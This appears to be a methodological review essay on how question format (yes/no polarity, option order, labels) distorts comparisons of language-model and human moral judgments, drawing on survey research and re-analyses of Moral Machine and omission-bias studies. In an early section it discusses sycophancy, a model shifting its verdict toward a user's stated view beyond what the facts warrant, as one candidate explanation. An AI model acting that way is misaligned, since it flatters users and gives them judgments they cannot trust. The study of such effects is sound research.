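# Response-format artifacts in comparisons of model and human moral judgment

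## Three explanations for a gap between model and human moral judgments

Researchers often compare the moral judgments of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with those of people. They give a human sample and a model identically worded dilemmas from moral psychology and measure the difference between their answers, the model–human gap. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) gives two reasons for caring about this gap: people increasingly rely on models for moral decisions, and some researchers propose using models as participants in psychology experiments.

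A driver hits a deer and badly injures it, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in a set of test questions for language models. Suppose a researcher asks people and a model one yes-or-no question, whether they approve of the friend killing the deer. Among the people, 70% say yes, and the model says yes in 40 of 100 runs with the same text. (These figures are invented.) The obvious explanation for the 30-point gap is that the model is more reluctant than people to end an animal's suffering by killing it.

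The gap may reflect a difference in values. A respondent's stance is its position on a dilemma, estimated after the researcher has balanced out the effects of format. The gap is a value difference if the model's stance is more opposed to the killing than people's across logically equivalent forms of the question.

But the prompt may have come from a user who wrote that killing the animal felt wrong. Some of the 60 noes may then be sycophancy, meaning that the model's answer moved towards the user's view or interest by more than the facts given warrant. For example, the model has a reason to change its answer if the user mentions that a vet is ten minutes away, but very little reason if the user says only "I could never do that".

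The remaining explanation is a response-format artifact, a change in the recorded answer caused by a feature of the question or answer options that has no bearing on the moral issue. A model biased towards the word "no" could produce the 40% without any particular view of mercy killing. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined earlier work on how far models agree with people and found that the way the options were presented had confounded the results. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change answers, and they concluded that the earlier claims about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

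### Why a single question cannot choose between them

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, complain that evaluations tend to use one setup and treat the verdict as a property of the model. The problem is easy to see with a yes/no question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives the model a story, asks "Do you APPROVE" followed by a description of one course of action, and adds "Answer ONLY with yes or no." The reply can be a single token, a small unit of model output that is often a whole word.

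That one token combines the verdict, the answer word and the word's position in the question. "No" rejects the course of action, but it is also the word "no" and the last option in the phrase "yes or no". A model could answer "no" because it objects to the killing, because it is biased toward that word, or because it is biased toward whichever option comes last. Asking a thousand more times would give a more precise percentage of "no" answers but would not show which of these explanations is correct.

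A researcher can learn more by changing the verb. Asking "Do you OPPOSE" the same course reverses the question's polarity, meaning which course of action a "yes" endorses. A respondent with a settled view should give opposite answers to the two versions. A model that says "no" to both is responding to something other than its stance (or has no stance, and truthfully neither approves nor opposes). *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Cheung, Maier and Lieder found such a yes–no bias, a tendency to give one of the two answers whichever course it endorses, in models but not in their human participants. Reversing the verb shows only that something is wrong. "No" still comes last in both versions, so the researcher cannot yet tell whether the model tends to choose the word "no" or the last option.

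A preference for inaction can also be confused with a preference for the word "no". Lee and colleagues present the deer case in two versions. In one, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says so, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend do it. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless stopped, and the question is whether the driver will intervene. Answering "no" leaves the deer alive and suffering in the first version and dead in the second. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both questions as omission bias, a preference for inaction regardless of the outcome. They found this pattern in Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, on 55% of 218 scenarios. Because "no" means inaction in both versions, a model that simply favored the word would get the same score.

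Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die can answer "no" twice without contradiction. Whether the difference between acting and not acting matters morally is itself a moral question, and rewording the prompt doesn't settle it. A researcher has to take a position on that question before calling the result an artifact. An effect of the order of two printed words requires no such position, because the order clearly doesn't matter morally.

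### What changes when one feature is reversed

Researchers can distinguish the explanations by changing one feature of the prompt and holding the rest fixed. The table shows which action the answer endorses (killing the deer or leaving it alive) rather than the word the model uses to endorse it, which will often have to change.

| Feature reversed | Value difference | Sycophancy | Response-format artifact |
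|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity: "approve?" becomes "oppose?" | Same course | Same course, since the user's side has not moved | Other course, if the model repeats the same word or picks the same position |
| Option order: "yes or no" becomes "no or yes" | Same course | Same course | Other course if the pull is towards a position; same course if it is towards a word |
| Wording: a paraphrase with the same facts | Same course | Same course, unless the paraphrase also changes what the model can infer about the user | Other course if the pull comes from the phrasing |
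| The user's stated side | Same course | Moves towards the user's new side | Same course |

A value difference survives all four reversals. An artifact may show up under only some of them, so passing one test is weak evidence of a value difference. For example, changing the order of the options reveals a position effect, which is a pull towards the first or last option regardless of its content, but it doesn't reveal a pull towards the word "no".

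Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that wording affects verdicts. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and had four models judge the originals and rewritten versions. Trivial edits, such as removing a sentence or altering the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is hard to distinguish from the noise floor of 4% to 13%, the rate at which a model's verdict changes when the identical prompt is repeated. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. In more than a third of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under the trivial edits but changed under the retelling, so testing only trivial edits would have made those verdicts look stable.

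The wording row is the most ambiguous of the four. Changing "I shouted at my sister" to "the main person shouted at their sister" keeps the quarrel the same but removes the user, whom a sycophantic model might have favored. A changed judgment could therefore belong in either of the last two columns. Huang's prompts avoid this ambiguity because they state no user view, so deference to a stated opinion cannot explain shifts in those answers.

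The direction of the change in verdict matters in the bottom row. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line of self-justification to the narrator's account, along the lines of "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models often blamed the narrator more. The verdict changed in response to what the user said, but sycophancy would have led the models to blame the narrator less.

### What survey researchers already knew

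The idea that an answer depends partly on the questionnaire comes from the study of opinion polls. In 1974 the General Social Survey, a long-running interview survey of American adults, asked random halves of its sample different forms of a question about women in politics. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) gives the results, which Schuman and Presser first reported in their 1981 book on question form. Among respondents asked to agree or disagree that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women, 47.0% agreed. Among those offered a choice between men, women and "equally suited", 33.1% picked men. When the experiment was repeated in 1982, the figures were 37.7% and 24.4%.

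Survey researchers use the term "acquiescence" for the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It probably does not account for all of the 14 points, because the second form also offered a moderate answer that the first had not stated. The order of the options also affects answers. In 1984, the same survey showed people a card listing thirteen qualities a child might have and asked them to choose the three most desirable. "Has good manners" was chosen by 26.4% of those who saw it at the top of the card and 10.1% of those who saw it at the bottom. One explanation is that people give early items more thought and settle for an acceptable answer before they reach the end. The same theory predicts an advantage for the last option when an interviewer reads the options aloud.

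Between 1974 and 1982, the share choosing men fell by about nine points on both forms of the politics question. Schuman and Scott therefore note that either form would have shown the same trend, as long as the researcher used it throughout. Researchers commonly follow similar reasoning when they give a model exactly the questions that the human sample saw. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, for instance, acknowledges that models may favour certain positions or labels, but keeps the original wording, options and rating scales in its main analysis to allow a direct comparison with people.

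Using the same question format for two groups removes the format's effect from the comparison only if it biases both groups equally. The 1982 data illustrate what happens when it does not. On the agree–disagree form, 54.5% of people with fewer than twelve years of schooling chose men, against 24.3% of those with more than twelve, a gap of 30 points. On the forced-choice form, the figures were 32.7% and 19.9%, a gap of 13 points. Both groups answered identical questions each time, yet changing the format removed more than half of the apparent disagreement between them. The pattern was weaker in 1974 and fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same problem applies to comparisons between a model and a human sample. If models have a yes–no bias that people lack, asking both the same question preserves the artifact in full.

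### The same respondent, asked every way

Pollsters had to split their samples because someone who has just approved of a policy will remember that answer when asked "do you oppose it?" Each person got one form, and the researcher learned the average effect across a population. A model accessed through its programming interface keeps no memory between requests unless the researcher supplies one. Huang sent 1,353,104 separate single-turn requests to ten recent models, covering twenty dilemmas and 226 templates for two-option questions, and so could compare each model's answers to different forms. Researchers can therefore counterbalance thoroughly by presenting every item in matched versions that reverse an irrelevant feature, so that its effect cancels in the average.

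Researchers need to check that a model is answering without memory. Huang first queried Gemini 3 Flash, one of the ten models, through a client program that added its own context. Huang set those results aside after finding that they differed from the results of direct requests by an average of 0.34 on a stance scale from −1 to +1, a gap large enough to be mistaken for a difference in values.

If 70% of people approve of killing the deer, the split reflects disagreement among them, whereas a model that approves in 40% of repeated calls is giving inconsistent answers. More calls give a more precise estimate of that inconsistency on this dilemma but no information about other dilemmas. Huang therefore treats the dilemma as the unit of evidence, which leaves at most eighteen units per comparison from well over a million calls.

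### Apportioning the gap

The three explanations can all be true of the same answer, so the useful question is how much of the gap each accounts for. The deer example shows how to start measuring this. Suppose the researcher now asks both people and the model whether they oppose the killing. People answer consistently, with 30% saying yes and 70% saying no. The model says "no" 80% of the time.

| Question | People endorsing the killing | Model calls endorsing it | Gap |
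|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you approve?" | 70% | 40% | −30 points |
| "Do you oppose?" | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Average of the two | 70% | 60% | −10 points |

Of the original 30 points, 10 reflect a difference in stance and 20 come from the question's form, because the model leans towards "no" whichever course that endorses. A researcher who had asked only the reversed question would have concluded that the model favours mercy killing more than people do. A gap of zero can also mislead, because a real difference in stance and a format effect of opposite sign can cancel out.

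The remaining ten points are provisional. The researcher has not yet tried a paraphrase, and if the prompt included the user who felt that killing was wrong, part of the remainder may be sycophancy. The split also will not carry over to other dilemmas. Huang found that the two polarities agree when a model is firmly decided and diverge when it is close to a tie. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva likewise found the most flips in morally ambiguous cases. Researchers tend to choose dilemmas because the answer is contested, so I expect format to account for an unusually large share of any gap they find on those items.

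## When the answer depends on which course is called yes

In the invented deer example, two thirds of the gap disappeared once the researcher asked about opposing the killing as well as approving of it. So the first check on any reported gap is whether it rests on one polarity. The researcher puts each dilemma to the model in both polarities, in separate calls, and adds up the yeses:

yes–no bias = P("yes" to "approve?") + P("yes" to "oppose?") − 1

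A respondent with a settled view scores zero, because each "yes" to one question goes with a "no" to the other. The people in the deer example score 0.70 + 0.30 − 1 = 0. The model scores 0.40 + 0.20 − 1 = −0.40, and the minus sign means a lean towards "no". Asking only one of the questions misstates the model's stance by half that amount, 20 percentage points.

### Separating inaction from "no"

Lee and colleagues illustrate omission bias, the preference for inaction whatever the outcome, with a medical example. A model advises letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled, but advises against scheduling it if it is not, although the patient and the risks are the same.

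The usual moral dilemmas are badly suited to measuring this. Baron and Goodwin (2020) point out in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that the option with the better consequences normally requires someone to act, while the option that respects a moral rule means doing nothing. If the question is "would you do it?", "yes" therefore selects the option that follows cost–benefit reasoning (the CBR course). A "no" could come from respect for the rule, a preference for inaction or a bias towards the word "no" itself.

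The remedy is to vary action and "yes" independently, as Cheung, Maier and Lieder did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates their idea with a roommate who needs help while you have a meeting. Helping means leaving if you are already in the meeting, but staying if you are already with your roommate. In either situation, "yes" can mean helping or not helping, depending on how the question is worded. The percentages below are invented.

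| Where you are | Question | To help, you must | Answer that means "help" | Model chooses to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the meeting | "Do you leave to help?" | Act | Yes | 25% |
| In the meeting | "Do you stay rather than help?" | Act | No | 45% |
| With your roommate | "Do you stay and help?" | Do nothing new | Yes | 55% |
| With your roommate | "Do you go to the meeting?" | Do nothing new | No | 75% |

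The average of the four rows, 50%, estimates the model's stance. The model helps in 65% of cases when helping means doing nothing new and in 35% when it means acting, so the omission effect is 30 points. It helps in 60% of cases when "no" means help and in 40% when "yes" does, so the pull towards "no" is 20 points. Someone who asked only the first question would have estimated 25% and might have called the model callous. This arithmetic assumes that the two effects add up, which stops being true when the percentages get close to 0% or 100%.

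Lee and colleagues' test pairs correspond to the first and last rows. These rows differ by 50 points, which is the sum of the omission effect and the word effect. Their results show how much the combined figure varies between models. Within each of three model families, the larger model answered "no" to both questions less often than the smaller one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for example, did so in 11% of scenarios, compared with 49% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned toward "yes" instead, answering "yes" to both questions in 23% of scenarios and "no" to both in 6%.

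The rate of double noes also depends on how the dilemmas are chosen. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated adherents of different ethical theories disagreed. Averaged over the eight models, the rate was about 30% on those scenarios, against 17% on a random draw from the full pool. A rate measured on scenarios selected for disagreement does not carry over to ordinary moral questions.

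### A value difference and an artifact from the same experiments

Cheung and colleagues began with a representative sample of 285 Americans and 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other thirteen set cost–benefit reasoning against a moral rule, in cases such as medically assisted suicide or whistleblowing. Dolan lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. The researchers had the models either advise on a decision or play the person making it.

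Models were more altruistic than people on the collective problems. On the moral dilemmas, they endorsed inaction more than people did, and according to Dolan this held whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. This counts against a simple rule-following explanation. Judging from this study alone, however, a bias towards answering "no" could explain part of the preference for inaction wherever "no" meant leaving things as they were.

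The second study dealt with that possibility. With 474 new participants and a plan registered in advance, Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" changed places while the physical action stayed the same. The stronger omission bias appeared again, and next to it a tendency in most of the models to answer "no" whichever course that endorsed. People showed no such tendency. (The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gives 490 participants for this study and names GPT-4o as the one exception among the models, so anyone quoting figures should check which version they come from.)

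The omission bias may reflect a difference in values, because it persists when "yes" and "no" are swapped and concerns a real moral question. The pull towards "no" may instead be an artifact, since nobody holds a moral view about which course a questionnaire should call "yes".

A third study, also preregistered, had 491 participants and took its dilemmas from posts on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, such as whether to help a roommate or whether to spend an evening with a partner or with friends. Models showed both biases, so the effects do not depend on the stylised cases that moral psychologists favour. 404 Media, apparently describing these everyday dilemmas, puts the average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions at 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. Subtracting the human figure leaves about 5 to 29 points as the format's contribution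 to the gap between models and people.

The finding about altruism also depends on which option required action. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or carrying on as before. Models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on, as in staying in a job you hate because it helps many people. Averaging the two versions puts models at roughly 75% and people at roughly 50%, a difference of about 25 points. A researcher who had asked only about altruism that required action would have found no difference, while one who had asked only about altruism that meant carrying on would have found a difference of about 50 points.

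Lee and colleagues object that thirteen dilemmas, all setting consequences against rules, are too few to estimate individual models reliably. That is a fair objection to ranking the four models, but a weaker one to the main result, which recurred in three sets of human participants and in everyday dilemmas as well as the original ones.

### Whether chat training is the cause

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The base version was trained only to continue text. The chat version was fine-tuned, or trained further, to be a useful assistant. The third, Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases and that the other two did not.

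This is decent evidence that chat training introduced the biases in Llama 3.1. The base and chat versions share their original training, so their differences arose later, and Centaur shows that further training does not produce the biases by itself. The comparison doesn't show which part of chat training is responsible. Chat training usually combines practice at following instructions, human ratings of answers and lessons in refusing harmful requests. A habit of saying "no" could plausibly come from the lessons in refusal or from something else. A base model that answered more or less at random would also have no measurable bias, so the base model's lack of bias is informative only if its answers also differ systematically between dilemmas.

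The evidence is thinner outside that family. Newer chat models from the big laboratories have all had this sort of training, yet among the ten that Huang tested, the yes–no contrast ranged from −0.91 to nearly zero on a scale from −1 to +1. Chat training evidently does not always produce a large bias. In the published article, Cheung and colleagues claim only "some evidence" that fine-tuning induces the two biases. Researchers comparing models with people should therefore measure the bias in each model rather than infer it from how the model was trained.

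### Is it really the word "no"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, went looking for the opposite tendency, the acquiescence known from opinion polls. He gave five models two-option questions about legal texts. The neutral form of a question might ask what kind of clause this is and offer "Valid" or "Void". Other forms asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", each to be answered "yes" or "no". (A further form, "Don't you agree…?", adds social pressure to the change of format.)

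In English, switching from the neutral form to the plain yes/no form raised the number of answers equivalent to "void" in every model, with relative increases of 31% to 203%. The largest was in Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, which went from 690 such answers to 2,088 out of 3,394 questions. The smallest was in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which went from 1,626 to 2,131. Both models ended up giving such answers to a little over 60% of the questions, so their increases differ mainly because Mistral started lower.

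There were fewer yeses to "Is this clause valid?", whereas human-style acquiescence would have produced more. Braun reports that noes rose for both "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?", except in one model under the second wording. A habit of disagreeing would have produced "yes" to the second question, so Braun concludes that the pull is towards the word "no" itself, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

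His published counts do not support that last step. He compared the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" form with the number of second-option answers to the neutral form. But someone who answers "no" to "do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is endorsing the first option. The check from the start of this section avoids the mismatch. A consistent respondent answers "no" to exactly one of the "agree" and "disagree" forms of each question, so the "no" answers to both forms should add up to 3,394.

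| Model | "No" to "agree?" | "No" to "disagree?" | Total (3,394 if consistent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 2,505 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 2,712 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 2,442 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 2,374 |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 3,453 |

Four of the five models said "no" too rarely across the pair, and GPT-4o said it too often by only 59 answers. Under both wordings, all five chose the second option more often than they had in the neutral form. This shift looks more like a tendency to reject the statement offered than a preference for one word. It could also come from the baseline, because the neutral form always printed the first option first, which may have drawn extra answers to it.

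Braun's data show that switching to a yes/no format can change a model's answers substantially, and that the change is not human-style acquiescence. But the data are poor support for the yes–no bias that Cheung and colleagues found, and it would be a mistake to cite them as a replication. Braun asked about contracts and legal definitions rather than moral dilemmas, tried only one wording per form, and found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

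### "He should" against "he should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas from fields such as medicine, finance and war. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a shop that would be easy to rob. They asked each model to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" in one version and "He should not rob the store" in another. They sampled each model 30 times per version.

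They prefer polarity pairs to free paraphrases. If two paraphrases get different verdicts, the model may have had good reason to read them differently, and nobody can say in advance how much the verdicts may differ. The proposals in a polarity pair differ by a single word, and we know in advance that a coherent model that agrees with one should disagree with the other.

Elkins and Chun count disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the act. On that scoring, four small open models with one to four billion parameters endorsed the act 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". The eight American commercial models went from 25% to 34%, and a group of four Chinese models fell from 37% to 21%. (The headline swing of 76 points comes from a longer sentence, "not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", which changes much more than polarity.)

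The formula for yes–no bias works here with "agree" in place of "yes", and Elkins and Chun use the same one. It gives averages of −0.54 for the small models, −0.08 for the American ones and +0.16 for the Chinese ones. In the robbery dilemma, however, the American models agreed that he should rob the shop in 40% of answers and that he should not in only 2%, which gives −0.58. Biases in opposite directions on different dilemmas cancel in an average, so the researcher needs the figure for each dilemma.

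It is less clear why the small models are so inconsistent. Elkins and Chun suspect that the models react to words like "rob" and skip the "not". A model that did this would agree with both proposals equally often. In the robbery case, the small models agreed with "should rob" 52% of the time and never agreed with "should not rob", so a pull towards "disagree" fits better. In another dilemma, a soldier is ordered to fire on a building that probably holds both terrorists and civilians. The small models scored 100% endorsement of firing in both versions, which Elkins and Chun describe as ignoring the negation. But by their own scoring, this means that the models agreed with "should fire" and disagreed with "should not fire" every time, which is consistent.

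Two people also read 198 of the responses, including the reasons the models gave after choosing. Of the 102 scored as endorsements, 39 did not endorse the act, and in 25 of those the model's reasons opposed it. The model had answered "disagree" to "he should not rob the store" and then explained why robbery was wrong. By the human coding, endorsement moved only from 34% to 26% between the two simple versions. Much of the reversal therefore seems to be in the forced one-word answer, while the model's apparent view shifts far less.

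The audit had no human participants, which seriously limits its use for comparing models with people. People can also be confused by phrasing such as "disagree that he should not". Until someone gives people the same proposals, the figures describe how unstable the models are and cannot be counted as part of a model–human gap.

### Saying "no" to both and meaning it

The two questions are not strict opposites, although all of these calculations treat them that way. "He should" and "he should not" cannot both be right, but both are wrong if the act is permissible without being required. Similarly, it is possible to neither approve of an act nor oppose it. Suppose a model has no format bias and truthfully neither approves nor opposes in 20% of calls. It answers "no" to both questions in those calls and scores −0.20, the same score that a bias toward the word "no" could produce.

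Huang calls the two polarities "intended complements" and notes that a respondent who is indifferent, and so answers each at chance, adds nothing to the measured bias. That is correct if the respondent does answer at chance, but it does not cover one who takes the words literally and says "no" to both.

How much damage this does depends on the question. If the questions are "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay rather than help?", you must do one or the other, so answering "no" to both is a contradiction. Questions about decisions like these are therefore the better test. The forum-style questions are much more exposed. As 404 Media describes them, one version is whether I am in the wrong for doing something, and the other is whether I am in the wrong if I don't. A sensible person could answer "no" to both about most matters between roommates.

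People answering the same questions were also free to find both courses acceptable, yet their answers to the two versions differed by only 4.6 points. The wording alone therefore cannot account for differences of up to 33.7 points in the models. The remaining possibility is that models really are uncommitted more often than people, which would be a substantive finding about them rather than an artifact.

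Elkins and Chun think the problem rarely arises in practice, because only 1 of their 198 hand-coded responses called the act permissible but not required. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the models had to write "agree" or "disagree" before giving any reasons, with no middle option, and a respondent forced to pick a side will usually defend it. The count shows that models seldom explain a forced answer in those terms, but they might still choose a middle option if they had one.

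A truthful "neither" can produce two noes but not two yeses, so the surplus of yeses in four of Braun's models and the +0.16 for the Chinese models must have another cause. For a surplus of noes on "approve" and "oppose", it is safest to treat the measured bias as an upper limit and to repeat the dilemma as a choice between two courses of action that cover every possibility. Swapping the printed order of "yes" and "no" also helps, because someone who truthfully holds neither view has no reason to answer differently, and Huang found that in several models part of the contrast changed with the order.

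## Balancing option order and labels in two-option dilemmas

Asking a model to choose between two described outcomes removes the ambiguous "no", because the model has to name the outcome it chooses. But one outcome must still come first, and each needs a label such as "Case 1" or "(A)". A model can favour one position or label over the other. The best-documented example is a comparison of models with people in which the researcher had not balanced the labels.

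### The Moral Machine comparison

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave four models text versions of these dilemmas. In Case 1 of one scenario, the car drives straight on and kills three elderly people crossing on a red light. In Case 2, it swerves into a barrier and kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The model had to say which case was "better for autonomous driving".

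One answer reveals little about the reason for it, since these groups differ in age, in obedience to the law and in whether they are in the car. Takemoto therefore generated 50,000 scenarios (10,000 for GPT-4, because of the cost) and calculated an average marginal component effect, or AMCE, for each of nine attributes. For age, it is

AMCE = P(model spares a group that is young) − P(model spares a group that is old),

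averaged over all the other attributes. A model that always spares the young scores +1, and one that ignores age scores 0. The human figures, as bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, give them, include about 0.6 for humans over pets, 0.5 for young over old and 0.1 for women over men.

Takemoto found that most of the models agreed with people about sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to human preferences overall. Llama 2 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, differed more, and PaLM 2 leaned slightly towards saving the smaller group. Models often had stronger preferences than people, which he took as a sign that they might make "more uncompromising decisions".

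### Strong preferences from a model that always says "(B)"

Oh and Demberg re-ran the study on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and got virtually the same preferences. They then replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the scenarios. The model either gave an invalid answer or chose "(B)" almost every time, and its preferences reversed on nearly every attribute.

The reversal should have been impossible, because a model that always says "(B)" ignores the people in the scenario and so should have AMCEs of zero. The AMCEs were large because the scenario generator had distributed the attributes unevenly between the two labels. Eight invented scenarios illustrate this. Each sets a young group against an old one, and the model always picks Case 2.

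| Scenarios | Case 2 spares the young | Case 1 spares the young | Model spares the young | Apparent AMCE for youth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 6 | 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 |

The uneven row is close to what Oh and Demberg found in the real data. Old people were the favoured group under Case 1 in 6,385 scenarios and under Case 2 in only 2,071. Species, gender, fitness, social status and group size also split about three to one. The split for passengers against pedestrians was 24,831 to 0, so nobody could tell a preference for pedestrians from a preference for a label.

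The size of the artifact depends on both the imbalance and the model's lean. If *s* is the share of scenarios in which an attribute goes with Case 2, and *c* is the share of answers that are "Case 2", a model that ignores content has an apparent AMCE of

(2*s* − 1) × (2*c* − 1).

For youth, *s* was 0.755. A model that always picks the second label would therefore score +0.51, about the same as people.

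In its original run, however, Llama 2 chose Case 2 in 47% of its valid answers, which gives an artifact of only −0.03. The formula explains why the (A)/(B) results were so strong, but it cannot explain all of Llama 2's original profile. The model's preference for sparing men was larger than 0.1, according to bin Ahmad and Takemoto. Either Llama 2 responded to gender or its bias towards a label varied with the content.

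The fault may matter more for GPT-4. On balanced scenarios, it chose Case 2 in 59% of answers and Case 1 in 33%, and the rest were invalid. The same lean toward Case 2 on the original scenarios would have added about 0.14 to its score for sparing women. GPT-4 scored 0.4 on this attribute in bin Ahmad and Takemoto's study, compared with 0.1 for people, so the format could account for nearly half of that gap. This estimate is rough because it assumes an equal lean on every scenario.

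PaLM 2's results also look suspect. Takemoto reports that the model favoured humans, women, smaller groups, people of lower status and the less fit. A bias towards Case 2 would produce all five preferences. When he prompted the model to explain its choices, the explanations often cited fewer deaths, even when the groups were equal in size or the choice killed more people. This is consistent with the model selecting a label and then generating a reason for it, although Oh and Demberg did not re-run PaLM 2 to check.

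### Swapping the order, the labels or both

A researcher who wants to remove position and label effects has to decide whether to swap the order of the two outcomes, their labels, or both. Two orders and two ways of assigning the labels give four versions of each dilemma, and position and label effects produce different patterns of answers across them.

| Version | Printed first | Printed second | Model drawn to the first option | Model drawn to "Case 1" |
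|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Case 1: X | Case 2: Y | X | X |
| Labels reversed | Case 2: X | Case 1: Y | X | Y |
| Content reversed | Case 1: Y | Case 2: X | Y | Y |
| Order only | Case 2: Y | Case 1: X | Y | X |

The usual remedy is to run each dilemma in its original form and again with the outcomes swapped, then average the results. Each outcome then appears once in each position and once under each label, so the effects of position and label cancel. But because an outcome's position and label always change together, the researcher cannot separate the two effects.

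Running all four versions separates the position effect from the label effect. Suppose the model chooses X in 80%, 70%, 40% and 50% of calls, in the order of the table. Its stance is the average, 60% for X. The position effect is the average of the two versions with X first minus the average of the two with X second, or 75% − 45% = 30 points towards the first option. The label effect is the average of the two versions that call X "Case 1" minus the average of the other two, or 65% − 55% = 10 points towards "Case 1". As with yes–no bias, this arithmetic assumes that the effects are additive.

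Oh and Demberg ran the first three versions on four open models, using a new set of scenarios with the attributes balanced. The figures below are the percentages of valid answers that chose a different outcome than under the original prompt. The last column covers sixteen prompts, which also varied details such as the punctuation between sections.

| Model | Labels reversed | Content reversed | "(A)/(B)" | Same outcome in all sixteen |
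|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 52% | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 78% | 38% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 43% | 36% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 19% | 20% | 12.6% |

The four-version table points to a position effect in Mistral's choices, although the Mistral row has been read as a preference for a particular label. Mistral chose a different outcome when the outcomes traded places. When the labels moved, it did so only 10% of the time, whereas a model choosing by label would have done so every time.

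Llama 3.1 70B's results are harder to interpret, since reversing only the labels changed its answers more than reversing the content did. Opposing position and label effects could explain this, as could the oddity of printing "Case 2" before "Case 1", an order Oh and Demberg suspect is rare in training data. The labels-only version is therefore useful for diagnosis but risky as a main measurement. Some of the switching may also be noise, because answers were sampled with some randomness and the comparison includes no repeat of the identical prompt.

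*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, treats reordering the options as the only workable remedy for order bias in models that researchers can reach only through a company's interface. Telling the model that the order is random or asking it to reason first does not remove the bias. *GYROval* also notes that researchers still disagree about the direction of the bias, which is a good reason to measure the effects of position and label in each model.

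### What was left after balancing

Two versions of OLMo, an open research model, had almost no preferences. They chose Case 2 in 99% and 96% of scenarios, and most of their AMCEs were close to zero. Oh and Demberg found a preference for saving passengers, but it was based on the few hundred times the models chose Case 1. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had more consistent preferences, many of which differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported.

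To test whether the models understood the task, Oh and Demberg replaced the dilemmas with easy choices, in which one case kills people and the other spares them. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time on average with "Case" labels and 94% with letters. Llama 2 7B chose correctly 90% of the time with "Case" labels but only 51% with letters, about what guessing would give.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the larger models understand the task but fail at moral reasoning, though their own breakdown by attribute supports a milder view. For each attribute, they used about a thousand scenarios in which the groups differed only in that attribute, and counted an answer as unstable unless three prompts all produced the same choice. With the content reversed, Llama 3.1 70B was unstable on 4% of choices between humans and pets and 16% of choices between more and fewer people. It was unstable on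 73% of choices for age and 76% for gender, close to the 75% expected if it had chosen at random each time.

The model's choices showed a firm preference on species, a fairly firm one on numbers, and no detectable preference on age or gender. Showing no preference between men and women is hardly a failure of moral reasoning. The lack of an age preference does differ from the human preference for sparing the young, and that difference remains after balancing.

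### Random or complete balancing

Complete balancing presents every dilemma in every version, while random balancing presents each dilemma once, in a random order. Random balancing requires fewer presentations and works well for very large sets. In Oh and Demberg's regenerated scenarios, the old were the favoured group 4,176 times under Case 1 and 4,186 times under Case 2.

Randomizing the option order can leave a small set of dilemmas unbalanced. With 50 dilemmas, one side or the other will be listed first in at least 32 of them about one time in fifteen. If the split is 32 to 18, a model that always picks the first option would appear to favour one side by 64% to 36%. Randomizing also presents each dilemma in only one order, so the researcher cannot see which verdicts depend on the order.

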